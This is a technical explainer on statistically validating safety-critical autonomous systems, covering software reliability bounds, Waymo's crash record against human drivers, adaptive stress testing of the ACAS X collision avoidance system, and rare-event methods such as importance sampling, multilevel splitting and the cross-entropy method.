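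Suppose an engineer will commit only to $\pi$, the probability that the program is fault-free. Let $x$ be the chance that a faulty version would have passed the whole test. After a clean test, the chance of surviving another period of the same length is

$$\frac{\pi + (1-\pi)x^2}{\pi + (1-\pi)x}$$

The engineer does not know $x$, so the method uses the value that makes this fraction smallest. With $\pi$ at 0.5, that value is 0.41, and the chance of surviving is 83%, compared with the 50% the engineer could guarantee before the test.

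| Probability of being fault-free, before the test | Worst-case chance of surviving a period as long as the test | Worst-case chance for a period ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 93% |

The worst case for the next equal period is a program that fails roughly once in the length of the test. A program that failed much more often would probably have failed during the test, and one that failed much less often would probably survive the next period too. The prediction therefore holds up fairly well over periods about as long as the test but weakens over longer ones. Over a very long period, the worst case falls back to $\pi$, the same as without the test.

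Conservative inference is probably the most useful of the Bayesian replies because it makes clear which belief the conclusion depends on. That belief still needs evidence, and the method still assumes that the tests resemble real use.

### Less demanding targets

Many systems do not need a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. A reactor's protection system may have to act only twice a year, so a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per demand can be enough, and 3,000 tests without a failure support that figure at 95% confidence. Ashmore notes in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers produced numerical estimates for the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the 1990s.

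Computers have since made stronger claims practical. By Ashmore's figures, it takes 4.61 million successful tests to support a claim, at 99% confidence, that the probability of failure is at most 1 in a million. His team's test environment ran 320 tests per second on each processor core, so a 32-core machine would finish in under eight minutes. Some programs have so few possible inputs that a computer can try them all. Three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags have about 134 million combinations, which the same machine could test in about four hours. A program that passes all of them has no faults of the kind tested, as long as its output depends only on those inputs and the tester can recognise a wrong answer.

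This does not work for software that has to run in real time, where the 4.61 million tests become 4.61 million hours of testing, which Ashmore considers barely plausible.

A modest but justified estimate can also be more useful than an extremely low one. Ashmore describes a system that fails if a single mechanical part fails, or if the software and its mechanical backup both fail. The single part has a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ and the backup has one of 10⁻². Analysts sometimes give software an absurdly low figure, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes the single part look like the weak point. If tests can justify only 10⁻² for the software, the software and backup together contribute 10⁻⁴, ten times as much as the single part, and the engineers should work on them first.

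Testing can also measure how often collision avoidance fails in simulated encounters. The large simulation study of ACAS Xa that Lee and colleagues cite must have produced roughly a thousand near mid-air collisions, enough to estimate the rate to within about 6% at 95% confidence. The doubt is about how well the simulated encounters match real ones.

### Driverless fleets

A large fleet can accumulate more operating hours than any laboratory could, but only after the system has entered service and the public is exposed to any failures. Even with a large fleet, gathering enough hours to check the strictest targets is slow. Ten thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century to reach 3 billion hours.

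Road deaths are much more common than that. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), starts from the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

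The fleets have since grown far beyond a hundred cars. Waymo (2026), the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. By the end of June, Waymo had reached 271.3 million, just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities, leaving out freeways and counting every crash regardless of fault:

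| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to strongly support the claim about injuries. They were in about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected at the human rate. The claim about serious injuries rests on only about three crashes, compared with an expected 58, but chance alone is a very poor explanation for that difference. Allowing for random variation, the true rate is likely to be at least 80% below the human one.

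Other studies found reductions of roughly similar size. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, as eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reported. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined about 50 million miles driven from 2021 to 2024. Operators of driverless cars must report even trivial scrapes, which human drivers seldom do, so the researchers read each crash description and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

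Some of the difference in injuries has little to do with driving. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept, 31 were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president said the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

The record also covers many versions of the software, which Waymo pools because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. Strictly speaking, the figures therefore describe the average of past versions, and a new release starts with no recorded miles.

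Waymo's driverless cars have not yet driven enough miles to show whether they are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving one up to the end of 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than Kalra and Paddock's partly because it counts every driver involved, and only on city streets. At this rate, human drivers would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, with a one in three chance of being in none.

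At the same rate, human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, but Waymo does not publish the deaths separately. The record would beat this human rate at 95% confidence only if at most one of those crashes was fatal. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. At the spring 2026 pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, the number of fatal crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance rises by about one each quarter.

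## Searching for the most likely path to a failure

Random tests, in a simulator or on the road, produce failures only by chance. In *adaptive stress testing*, the method that Lee and colleagues used on ACAS X, a learning program chooses the disturbances instead. It tries a sequence, then uses the score it receives to choose a more dangerous one. The aim is to find a failure, and then the most likely one.

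### An adversary in the simulator

The learning program is called the adversary, though it can act only through the disturbances. In an encounter between two aircraft, a run goes like this:

1. The simulator places both aircraft at fixed starting positions.
2. The adversary chooses what each pilot intends to do in the next second, such as turn left or climb faster.
3. The simulator runs the collision avoidance systems, pilots and aircraft forward by one second.
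4. The simulator reports how likely the chosen disturbances were under the disturbance model, whether an NMAC has occurred, and how close the aircraft have come.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until an NMAC occurs or 50 seconds have passed.

After the response delay, the pilot always climbs or descends as advised, and the adversary controls only the turns and the airspeed.

The search is for the most likely failure, as defined earlier, written out step by step:

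$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $E$ is the set of failure states. The likelihoods multiply because the model draws each step's disturbance independently, given the current state.

### The reward

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, whereas this objective is a product with a condition attached. Lee and colleagues bridge the gap with a reward in three parts:

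$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a fixed bonus of zero or more, and $d$ is the miss distance. Every failure gets the same bonus, whether the NMAC is at 10 feet or 90 feet. So once the adversary has found a failure, it can improve its score only by finding a more likely one.

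The third part works because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If one path has two steps with likelihoods 0.5 and 0.2, their product is 0.10 and their logarithms add up to −2.30. If another has two steps at 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the sum is −2.41. The first path wins on both counts, and this always holds, because a larger number always has a larger logarithm. (Lee and colleagues attribute the step to the logarithm's convexity, but it only needs the logarithm to be increasing.)

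Logarithms also keep the numbers manageable. Corso and colleagues mention an alternative that subtracts $\lambda p(\mathbf{x})$ from a measure of safety, where the engineer chooses the weight $\lambda$. The paths in the ACAS X experiments often had likelihoods near 10⁻¹⁷, so $\lambda$ would have to be about 10¹⁹ for likelihood to count as much as 100 feet of distance.

Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, but Lee and colleagues use no discount because it would distort the result. With a discount of 1% per step, the penalty for an unlikely disturbance in the fiftieth second would be only about 60% of the penalty for the same disturbance in the first. The adversary would therefore learn to delay its unlikely disturbances until the end.

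### When a near miss beats a failure

The reward is supposed to rank every failure above every safe run, but whether it does depends on the numbers. Suppose there is no bonus and the adversary has found two paths. One ends in failure and has a log-likelihood of −40. The other misses failure by 10 units and has a log-likelihood of −12.

| Path | Log-likelihood | Score with no bonus | Score with a bonus of 20 for failing | Score with a penalty of 1,000 for not failing |
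|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | −40 | −40 | −20 | −40 |
| Near miss by 10 units | −12 | −22 | −22 | −1,022 |

Without a bonus, the near miss scores higher than the failure, so the search returns a safe run even though it has already found a failure. Any bonus above 18 corrects this case. But a bonus of 20 would not be enough against a near miss by one unit with a log-likelihood of −1, which scores −2. To rule out such errors, the bonus or penalty has to exceed any advantage in likelihood that a safe run could have.

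Even so, *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) notes that the bonus is generally set to zero. That can work if the miss distance is large compared with the log-likelihoods. Two aircraft that avoid an NMAC are at least 100 feet apart at their closest point. If the distance is measured in feet, the penalty for a near miss is therefore at least 100, and the failure in the table would score higher without any bonus. The same 100 feet is less than 0.02 nautical miles, so with that unit the penalty would be tiny and the near miss would easily score higher than the failure.

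A fixed penalty is less fragile. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, subtract a large constant from every run that ends without a failure, and can add a term for distance. The constant is 10,000 in their example of a cart balancing a pole and 100,000 in their example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

An infinite penalty on safe runs would guarantee the right ranking, but it would give them all the same score, so the adversary could not distinguish a near miss from an uneventful flight. *Policy Validation*, a chapter of a 2022 textbook on automated decision-making, therefore suggests relaxing it, for instance to a penalty based on miss distance.

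The adversary can also receive guidance during the run. *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) rewards each step in proportion to how much it reduces the distance to failure. An aircraft that first turns away loses points, but it regains them when it turns back. Over a run, the gains and losses add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. Every failure ends at distance zero, so all failures from the same starting position receive the same total, and the guidance does not favour one over another.

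### Searching with random seeds

Lee and colleagues could not observe the internal state of the ACAS X prototypes, so they controlled the simulator's random seeds. Each second, the adversary picks a seed, and the list of seeds used so far stands in for the hidden state.

To decide which seeds to try, they adapted *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method also used in game-playing programs. The tree's root is the start of the encounter, each branch is a seed, and each node is a moment that the search can return to by replaying the seeds on the way there. Every run has three stages:

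- **Selection.** Starting from the root, the search follows branches that have scored well or that it has rarely tried.
- **Expansion.** When it reaches a moment that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node there.
- **Rollout.** It plays out the rest of the run with random seeds. The result then updates the average score of every branch followed.

In the selection stage, the search takes the branch with the highest value of

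$$Q + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $Q$ is the branch's average score so far, $n$ is how often the search has taken it, and $N$ is how often the search has visited the node it starts from. The constant $c$, which was 100 in these experiments, sets how much the search favours neglected branches.

Suppose the search has visited a node 100 times. One branch has averaged −300 over 60 tries and another has averaged −380 over three. Their values are −272 and −256, so the search tries the second branch next. If that branch keeps doing badly, its value will fall as $n$ grows, and the search will go back to the first.

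The algorithm can't try every seed, and a search that always tried new ones would never identify the good ones. It therefore adds a new seed at a node only while the node has fewer than $0.5N^{0.85}$ of them. After 2,000 runs, the root has about 320 branches, with an average of about six runs each. The selection rule gives more runs to the promising branches.

The goal of the search is to find the single best path, but a branch's average score mostly reflects random continuations. The best path is often found during a rollout, which the tree does not record in detail. The algorithm therefore stores the best-scoring list of seeds separately.

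This method only needs a simulator that can restart, accept a seed, advance one step, and report the likelihood, the miss distance and whether the run has failed or ended. A large simulator built from many separate components can do this without collecting all their internal states in one place.

However, the adversary can use only the disturbances that the disturbance model produces. A manoeuvre that occurs once in 10,000 steps has about a 3% chance of appearing among 320 random seeds. The search is therefore better at combining fairly ordinary disturbances than at finding a single extreme one. AdaStress, NASA's software for adaptive stress testing, also supports simulators that let the adversary set the random variables directly, which removes this limit.

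### Results on ACAS X

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs for each, and found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18. They also searched 100 encounters between three aircraft, with 1,000 runs for each, and found an NMAC in 25. The three aircraft started evenly spaced on a circle and headed for its centre, so they would meet after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened.

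These figures give the share of encounters in which a search for an NMAC found one, starting from positions that already made an NMAC likely, so they are not failure rates. They also do not show that three aircraft are more dangerous than two. The starting positions came from different models, and with only 100 encounters of each kind, chance could easily explain the gap between 18 and 25.

The comparison described earlier, in which tree search found NMACs and Monte Carlo testing found none, gave both methods the same clock time rather than the same number of runs, because building the tree takes computing time that random runs do not need. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a commercial driving system.

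The fixed starting positions may explain much of the ACAS X result. The main two-aircraft experiment used 200,000 runs from 100 starting positions. The large simulation study of ACAS Xa cited earlier had one NMAC per 5,700 encounters, though it tested a later version of the software. At that rate, 200,000 random encounters, each with a new starting position, would produce about 35 NMACs. Much of the risk may lie in starting positions that a sample of 100 is likely to miss.

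An engineer who only wants a collection of two-aircraft NMACs might therefore do just as well by simulating random encounters on a fast computer. Tree search is more useful for finding what could go wrong from a particular starting position, or for finding failures too rare to appear in a few million runs.

The search can also cover the starting positions. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing driverless cars, does this alongside a learned adversary. On the same budget, it found roughly 60% to 70% more valid failures than a learned adversary alone.

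### Later search methods

*Deep reinforcement learning* can improve a promising manoeuvre by adjusting it slightly, which tree search over seeds cannot do. It trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, and what the network learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. In a test with simulated driverless cars, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that this method produced failures with a higher probability of occurring than those from tree search, and used less computation. If the simulator's state is hidden, the network can have a memory of its past observations.

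Detailed simulators can be too slow for the many runs that such training needs. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) takes a failure found in a faster, less detailed simulator and adapts it to the detailed one with the *backward algorithm*. The adversary first trains from a point near the end of the known failure, where it has little left to do, and then from progressively earlier points.

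Another variant is for cases where nobody has a good probability model of what other road users will do. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) guides the search with human judgements about which moments are critical.

An adversary may also behave in ways that no real person would. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes this problem in tests of ship collision avoidance. An adversary that could change another ship's acceleration at short, fixed intervals tended to steer it continuously towards the ship under test. Researchers then let the adversary choose only waypoints, each of which had to bring the other ship closer to its destination. The routes became more realistic, but the search found only near-collisions. The system may cope well with a single ship that behaves plausibly, or the restriction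 may have ruled out the routes that would have caused a collision.

### What "most likely" measures

The crossing encounter described earlier, in which one pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft, has a likelihood of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. This figure is a probability density, which has to be multiplied by the size of a range of disturbances to give a probability, so it does not mean that the encounter would happen once in 190 million billion flights. Lee and colleagues describe it as an unnormalised measure of likelihood. The figure also leaves out how likely the starting positions were.

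A simple case from Lipkis and Agogino makes the difference clear. A drone with a broken controller flies for five seconds. In each second its altitude changes at random, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one metre. It fails if it ends up more than 15 metres too low, and the probability of that is 9.85 × 10⁻¹². The most likely failure is a steady drop of three metres every second. Its density depends on the unit of height:

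| Unit | Density of the most likely failure | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Metres | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² | 9.85 × 10⁻¹² |
| Feet | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 9.85 × 10⁻¹² |
| Centimetres | 1.7 × 10⁻²² | 9.85 × 10⁻¹² |

If all paths have five steps, changing the unit multiplies every density by the same factor, so the most likely path stays the same. But a simulation that stops at the first failure produces paths of different lengths. Two of the NMACs in the ACAS X experiments occurred after 36 and 48 seconds. If the disturbances were like the drone's, 12 extra calm seconds would make a path's density about 60,000 times smaller in metres but about 10³¹ times larger in kilometres, so which of two failures counted as "most likely" could depend on the unit alone.

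The choice of variable can change which failure is most likely, even when the paths are the same length. Suppose gust speeds follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 10 metres per second, and the logarithm of the speed has a standard deviation of 1. The density per metre per second peaks at 3.7 metres per second, but the density of the logarithm peaks at a speed of 10. If gusts at both speeds lead to failure, the most likely failure depends on which density the engineer uses. In the extreme case, an engineer could describe each run by the uniform random numbers from which the simulator generates its disturbances. Every path of a given length then has the same density, so no single failure is the most likely.

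Some rewards change the meaning of "most likely" further. For the car at the pedestrian crossing, Koren and colleagues replace the log-likelihood with a penalty based on how many standard deviations each disturbance is from its average. Five disturbances of one standard deviation each then receive the same total penalty as one disturbance of five standard deviations, even though the five small ones are about 22,000 times more likely under a normal distribution.

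The measure is still useful despite these objections. If the disturbances come from a short list, such as "brake hard" or "continue as normal", each path has a true probability and the problem of units disappears. With continuous disturbances, engineers can compare paths of equal length, using variables they chose beforehand for physical reasons. But they should not conclude that an NMAC between three aircraft, whose density was 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, is 100 billion times more likely than the crossing encounter, because the two encounters differ in length, in the number of random variables and in how the aircraft started.

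### One path among many

Koren and colleagues want to find the most likely failure because it reveals a way in which the system can fail and because no other failure can be more likely. *Policy Validation* similarly argues that if even the most likely failure is extremely implausible, engineers can feel more confident that the system is safe.

The second reason is weaker than it looks because the limit applies to each path separately, not to their total. Suppose one failing path has a probability of one in a million, and 10,000 others each have a probability of one in 100 million. The search correctly returns the first, but the others have a combined probability of one in 10,000, which is 100 times as high. Repairing only the first would reduce the failure probability by about 1%.

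The upper limit also holds only if the search has found the most likely path to failure. Tree search is certain to approach that path only as the number of runs grows without end. The best path found in 2,000 runs may be less likely, so its likelihood gives only a lower limit on that of the most likely path. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the search can settle on a local optimum and that it needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario.

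The most likely path can also be unrepresentative. If gusts are normally distributed around zero, the most likely 50-second flight has none. Any particular flight with typical gusts is about 70 billion times less likely, but there are so many such flights that the calm one will never happen. The most likely failure similarly contains only the disturbances needed to cause it. It is therefore a poor guide to how failures usually look, but its cause may be easier to see.

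Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, object that such searches tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored. They prefer to estimate the whole failure distribution. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) adds that a good estimate of the failure probability also yields the most likely failure, which calls into question the need for a separate search.

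One reply is that engineers rarely run just one search. The two-aircraft experiment produced 18 near mid-air collisions from different starting positions, with several distinct causes. Another reply, from Lipkis and Agogino, is that the most likely failure is the peak of the failure distribution, so it is a good place to start sampling other failures.

They also argue that the search depends less on the disturbance model than random testing does. In their drone example, if the standard deviation of the drone's movements were 1.2 metres instead of 1, the failure probability would be more than 1,100 times higher, but the most likely failure would still be a steady drop of three metres per second. An engineer who is unsure about the size of the disturbances can therefore trust the path more than any estimate of its probability. This robustness is perhaps the best argument for searching for a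 path, though it would not help if the model included the wrong kinds of disturbance.

### When the search finds nothing

In the 82 two-aircraft encounters where the search found no NMAC, it returned the best-scoring safe run. Some of these encounters could still have ended in an NMAC, the comparison with Monte Carlo testing suggests, because longer searches found NMACs that shorter ones had missed. How sure anyone can be after an unsuccessful search is still an open question, according to the Stanford AI Lab.

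An engineer can check whether a search is capable of finding a particular kind of fault by planting one. Lipkis and Agogino tested their method on a simulated drone that had to hover at the centre of a square while random disturbances pushed it about. The controller was supposed to leave the drone alone only near the centre, but a sign error they planted made it also ignore drift along the diagonals. Varying one coordinate at a time might not have revealed this. Deep reinforcement learning found the way out along the diagonals in about 10,000 runs, while Monte Carlo testing with an equal budget found no failures. If a search misses a planted fault, its failure to find real ones is little evidence that there are none. A search that finds the planted fault may still miss others that are harder to reach.

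## Estimating how often a system fails

Even a search that finds every planted fault does not show how often the system fails in operation. The simplest way to estimate this is Monte Carlo testing, in which the engineer divides the number of failures, $k$, by the number of random runs, $n$. This estimate is right on average, however complicated the system is, but when failures are rare it varies greatly from one batch of runs to the next.

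### The error of a simple count

Write $P$ for the failure probability. The relative error is the standard deviation of the estimate as a share of the true value:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \text{relative error} = \frac{1}{P}\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{n}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{nP}}$$

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of failures, which is $nP$ on average, rather than on the number of runs. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 failures, or about $100/P$ runs.

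The seven-step gust failure described earlier appears once in 250,000 runs on average, but measuring its rate to within 10% requires 25 million runs. At a thousand runs per second, that takes about seven hours. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, the same accuracy requires 100 billion runs, or more than three years.

The formula does not depend on the number of disturbances or the length of a run, which gives Monte Carlo testing a great advantage over most methods designed to improve on it.

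### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling draws runs from a proposal $q(x)$ under which failures are common. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ shows how to correct for the change:

$$P = \int_{\text{failures}} p(x)\,dx = \int_{\text{failures}} \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx$$

The last expression is an average over runs drawn from $q$, in which each failure counts as $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$ and each safe run counts as zero. The estimate is therefore

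$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{run } i \text{ fails}\}$$

If the proposal $q$ makes a failure a thousand times more common than it is under $p$, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. In a run with many steps, this weight is the product of the ratios of $p$ to $q$ at each step. The estimate is right on average as long as $q$ can produce every failure that $p$ can.

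The imaginary simulator with five trajectories shows how the choice of proposal matters. Three of its trajectories are failures, with a total probability of 0.01. One proposal draws the three failures equally often, and another draws them from the failure distribution, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

| Failing trajectory | Probability in operation | Weight under the equal proposal | Weight under the failure distribution |
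|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.01 |
| E | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 |

The weights average 0.01 under the equal proposal but vary from draw to draw. Every draw from the failure distribution has a weight of exactly 0.01, so a single run is enough.

This holds in general. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, give the variance of the estimate as

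$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\int_{\text{failures}} \frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)}\,dx \;-\; P^2\right)$$

If $q$ is the failure distribution, which equals $p(x)/P$ on the failures and zero elsewhere, the integral equals $P^2$ and the variance is zero. Writing this distribution down requires knowing $P$, the quantity being estimated, and which runs fail, so practical methods try to approximate it. A bad approximation can give a worse estimate than sampling from $p$ directly, because the integral becomes very large if $q$ is tiny where failures are fairly likely.

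### An example with one variable

Suppose a single disturbance follows a standard normal distribution, and the system fails if the disturbance exceeds 5. The failure probability is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, so Monte Carlo testing needs about 350 million runs to estimate it with a relative error of 10%.

Now suppose the engineer draws from a normal distribution centred on 5 instead. Half the runs fail, and each failure has the weight

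$$w(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-5)^2/2}} = e^{12.5-5x}$$

The weight is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ at 5 and 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ at 6. Despite this variation, about 570 runs are enough for an error of 10%.

A proposal closer to the failure distribution works even better. Just above 5, the normal curve falls off almost exactly like $e^{-5(x-5)}$. If the engineer draws from an exponential distribution with that shape, starting at 5, a single run estimates the failure probability with an error of about 7%.

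### A missed failure mode

If the system also fails when the disturbance is below −5, the true failure probability doubles to 5.73 × 10⁻⁷. An engineer who does not know about the new failures and still draws from the normal distribution centred on 5 will again get about 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, half the true value, with a calculated error that is still about 10%.

A million runs would reduce the calculated error to about 0.24%, but the estimate would still be half the true value, because a draw below −5 is now ten standard deviations from the centre of the proposal and has a probability of about 10⁻²³.

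The estimate is still right on average, because a draw that landed just below −5 would have a weight of about 2 × 10¹⁶, which would make up for all the draws that missed. But the true variance is so large that reaching an error of 10% would take about 10²⁵ runs, compared with 174 million for Monte Carlo testing. The engineer cannot see this because the calculated error depends only on the weights of the runs that occurred.

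The calculated error can therefore be small even when the proposal almost never reaches some failure modes. An engineer who knows about both modes can fix this by drawing half the runs from a normal distribution centred on 5 and half from one centred on −5, which again gives an error of 10% with about 570 runs. Because this fix requires knowing the modes in advance, there is good reason to search for failures from many starting points before estimating their probability.

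### Splitting a rare event into stages

*Multilevel splitting* reaches a rare failure through a series of fairly common events. It needs a score for each run, such as miss distance. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, it could work as follows:

1. The engineer runs the simulator 10,000 times and keeps the tenth of the runs that came closest to failure.
2. The computer copies the survivors until there are 10,000 runs again.
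3. It makes small random changes to the disturbances in each copy. It rejects any change that would take the run further from failure than the cut-off in step 1, and accepts the others in a way that respects the disturbance model.
4. The engineer keeps the closest tenth of these runs, and the process repeats.

The probability of failure is the product of the probabilities of passing each stage:

$$P = \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \dots \times \frac{1}{10} = \left(\frac{1}{10}\right)^{9} = 10^{-9}$$

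The technique in step 3 is called *Markov chain Monte Carlo*. For example, if a change makes the disturbances half as likely, the computer accepts it half the time. Alternatively, the computer can restart each surviving run from the moment it reached the cut-off, with new disturbances. This requires a simulator that can save its state or replay its seeds.

If the runs within each stage were independent, reaching an error of 10% would take about 8,100 runs per stage, or 73,000 in all, compared with 100 billion for Monte Carlo testing. For a failure probability of 10⁻¹², splitting would take about 130,000 runs over twelve stages, compared with 100 trillion for Monte Carlo testing. In practice, copies of the same run resemble one another, so splitting needs more runs than this.

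Splitting also depends on how runs are scored. In the two-sided example, the first stage would discard every run heading towards −5 if it kept only the runs with the highest values. Keeping the runs furthest from zero would preserve runs heading in either direction.

### Bridges between the stages

Splitting discards any run that misses the cut-off, even by a hair. In 2020, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the cut-offs with a gradual penalty. At stage $k$, they sample runs in proportion to

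$$p(x)\,e^{-\beta_k d(x)}$$

where $d(x)$ is the distance to failure, which is zero for runs that fail. With $\beta_k$ at zero, this is the disturbance model. As $\beta_k$ grows, it approaches the failure distribution.

The gradual penalty lets the method use the gradient of $d$, which shows how to change the disturbances to bring a run closer to failure. The method then estimates the ratio between each stage and the next, and multiplies these ratios. Each estimate is accurate only if the two stages' distributions overlap, so a neural network transforms every stage's distribution to resemble the same normal distribution, which increases the overlap.

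Sinha and colleagues compared the methods using the same number of simulations for each, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the test. The table gives the root-mean-square relative error over ten trials.

| Test | Failure probability | Monte Carlo | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underpowered car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, first design | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
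| Rocket landing, second design | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Car racing, AttentionAgentRacer | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Car racing, WorldModelRacer | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The rocket must land within 15 metres of the centre of a pad, and 100 random variables describe the wind gusts. The method is accurate enough here to guide design. It showed with confidence that the first rocket fails more often than the target of one landing in 100,000. Monte Carlo testing on the same budget could not show this.

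Other researchers had formally verified the hill-climbing car's neural network controller for every starting position in a given range, but only when the car starts at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, it failed about 16 times in a million. The failures form a very irregular region, which splitting explored poorly with its small random changes. This explains how splitting could do worse than simple counting.

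AttentionAgentRacer is more than twice as likely as the other racing program to have a disastrous race, with a score of 150 or less. Testing for average performance would not have revealed this, because the two programs have almost the same average score, 903 and 899.

Neural bridge sampling requires a known disturbance model and either a simulator that supplies gradients or an approximation to them. Its theoretical guarantees apply only in the limit of many samples, and only if the random changes explore each stage thoroughly. In a simple two-variable test problem, plain Monte Carlo was more efficient for failure probabilities above about one in a thousand.

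### Learning a proposal: the cross-entropy method

Splitting does not need an explicit proposal. The *cross-entropy method* instead chooses a family of proposals, such as normal distributions with an adjustable centre, and gradually moves towards the best one:

1. Start with the disturbance model as the proposal.
2. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal and score them.
3. Set a threshold that the most dangerous tenth of the runs exceed. If more than a tenth of the runs already fail, use the definition of failure itself.
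4. Weight each run beyond the threshold by $p(x)/q(x)$, and fit a new proposal to the weighted runs. For a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the new centre is their weighted average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the threshold reaches failure.
6. Draw a new batch from the final proposal and calculate the importance sampling estimate.

In the one-sided example, with large batches, the method reaches the failures in four rounds:

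| Round | Centre of the proposal | Threshold | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 5 | 5.19 |

The final centre, 5.19, is the average of the failure distribution. A proposal centred there is about as efficient as the one centred on 5, and the engineer did not need to know in advance where to centre it.

The name comes from the quantity that the fit minimises. With $q_\theta$ for the proposal with parameters $\theta$, it is

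$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{failures}}\left[-\log q_\theta(x)\right]$$

This average over the failure distribution is called the cross-entropy. It becomes very large if the proposal gives almost no probability to some of the failures, so in theory the method should avoid missing a failure mode. But the engineer can calculate the average only from failures already found, so the fit ignores any mode missing from them.

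The family of proposal distributions also has to match where the failures occur. When failures occur on both sides, a single normal with a fixed spread is best centred at zero, which makes it the same as Monte Carlo testing. If the spread can change, the normal widens to cover both tails, and reaching a 10% error takes about 2,700 runs instead of 570.

### Proposals that depend on the state

Long simulations make a good proposal harder to find because small errors multiply. Suppose the failure distribution is normal at each step, and the proposal has the right spread but is off-centre by 0.3 standard deviations every time. Over $T$ steps, the squared relative error of a single run is

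$$e^{0.09T} - 1$$

With 20 steps, an error of 10% takes about 500 runs. With 200 steps, it takes 6.6 billion.

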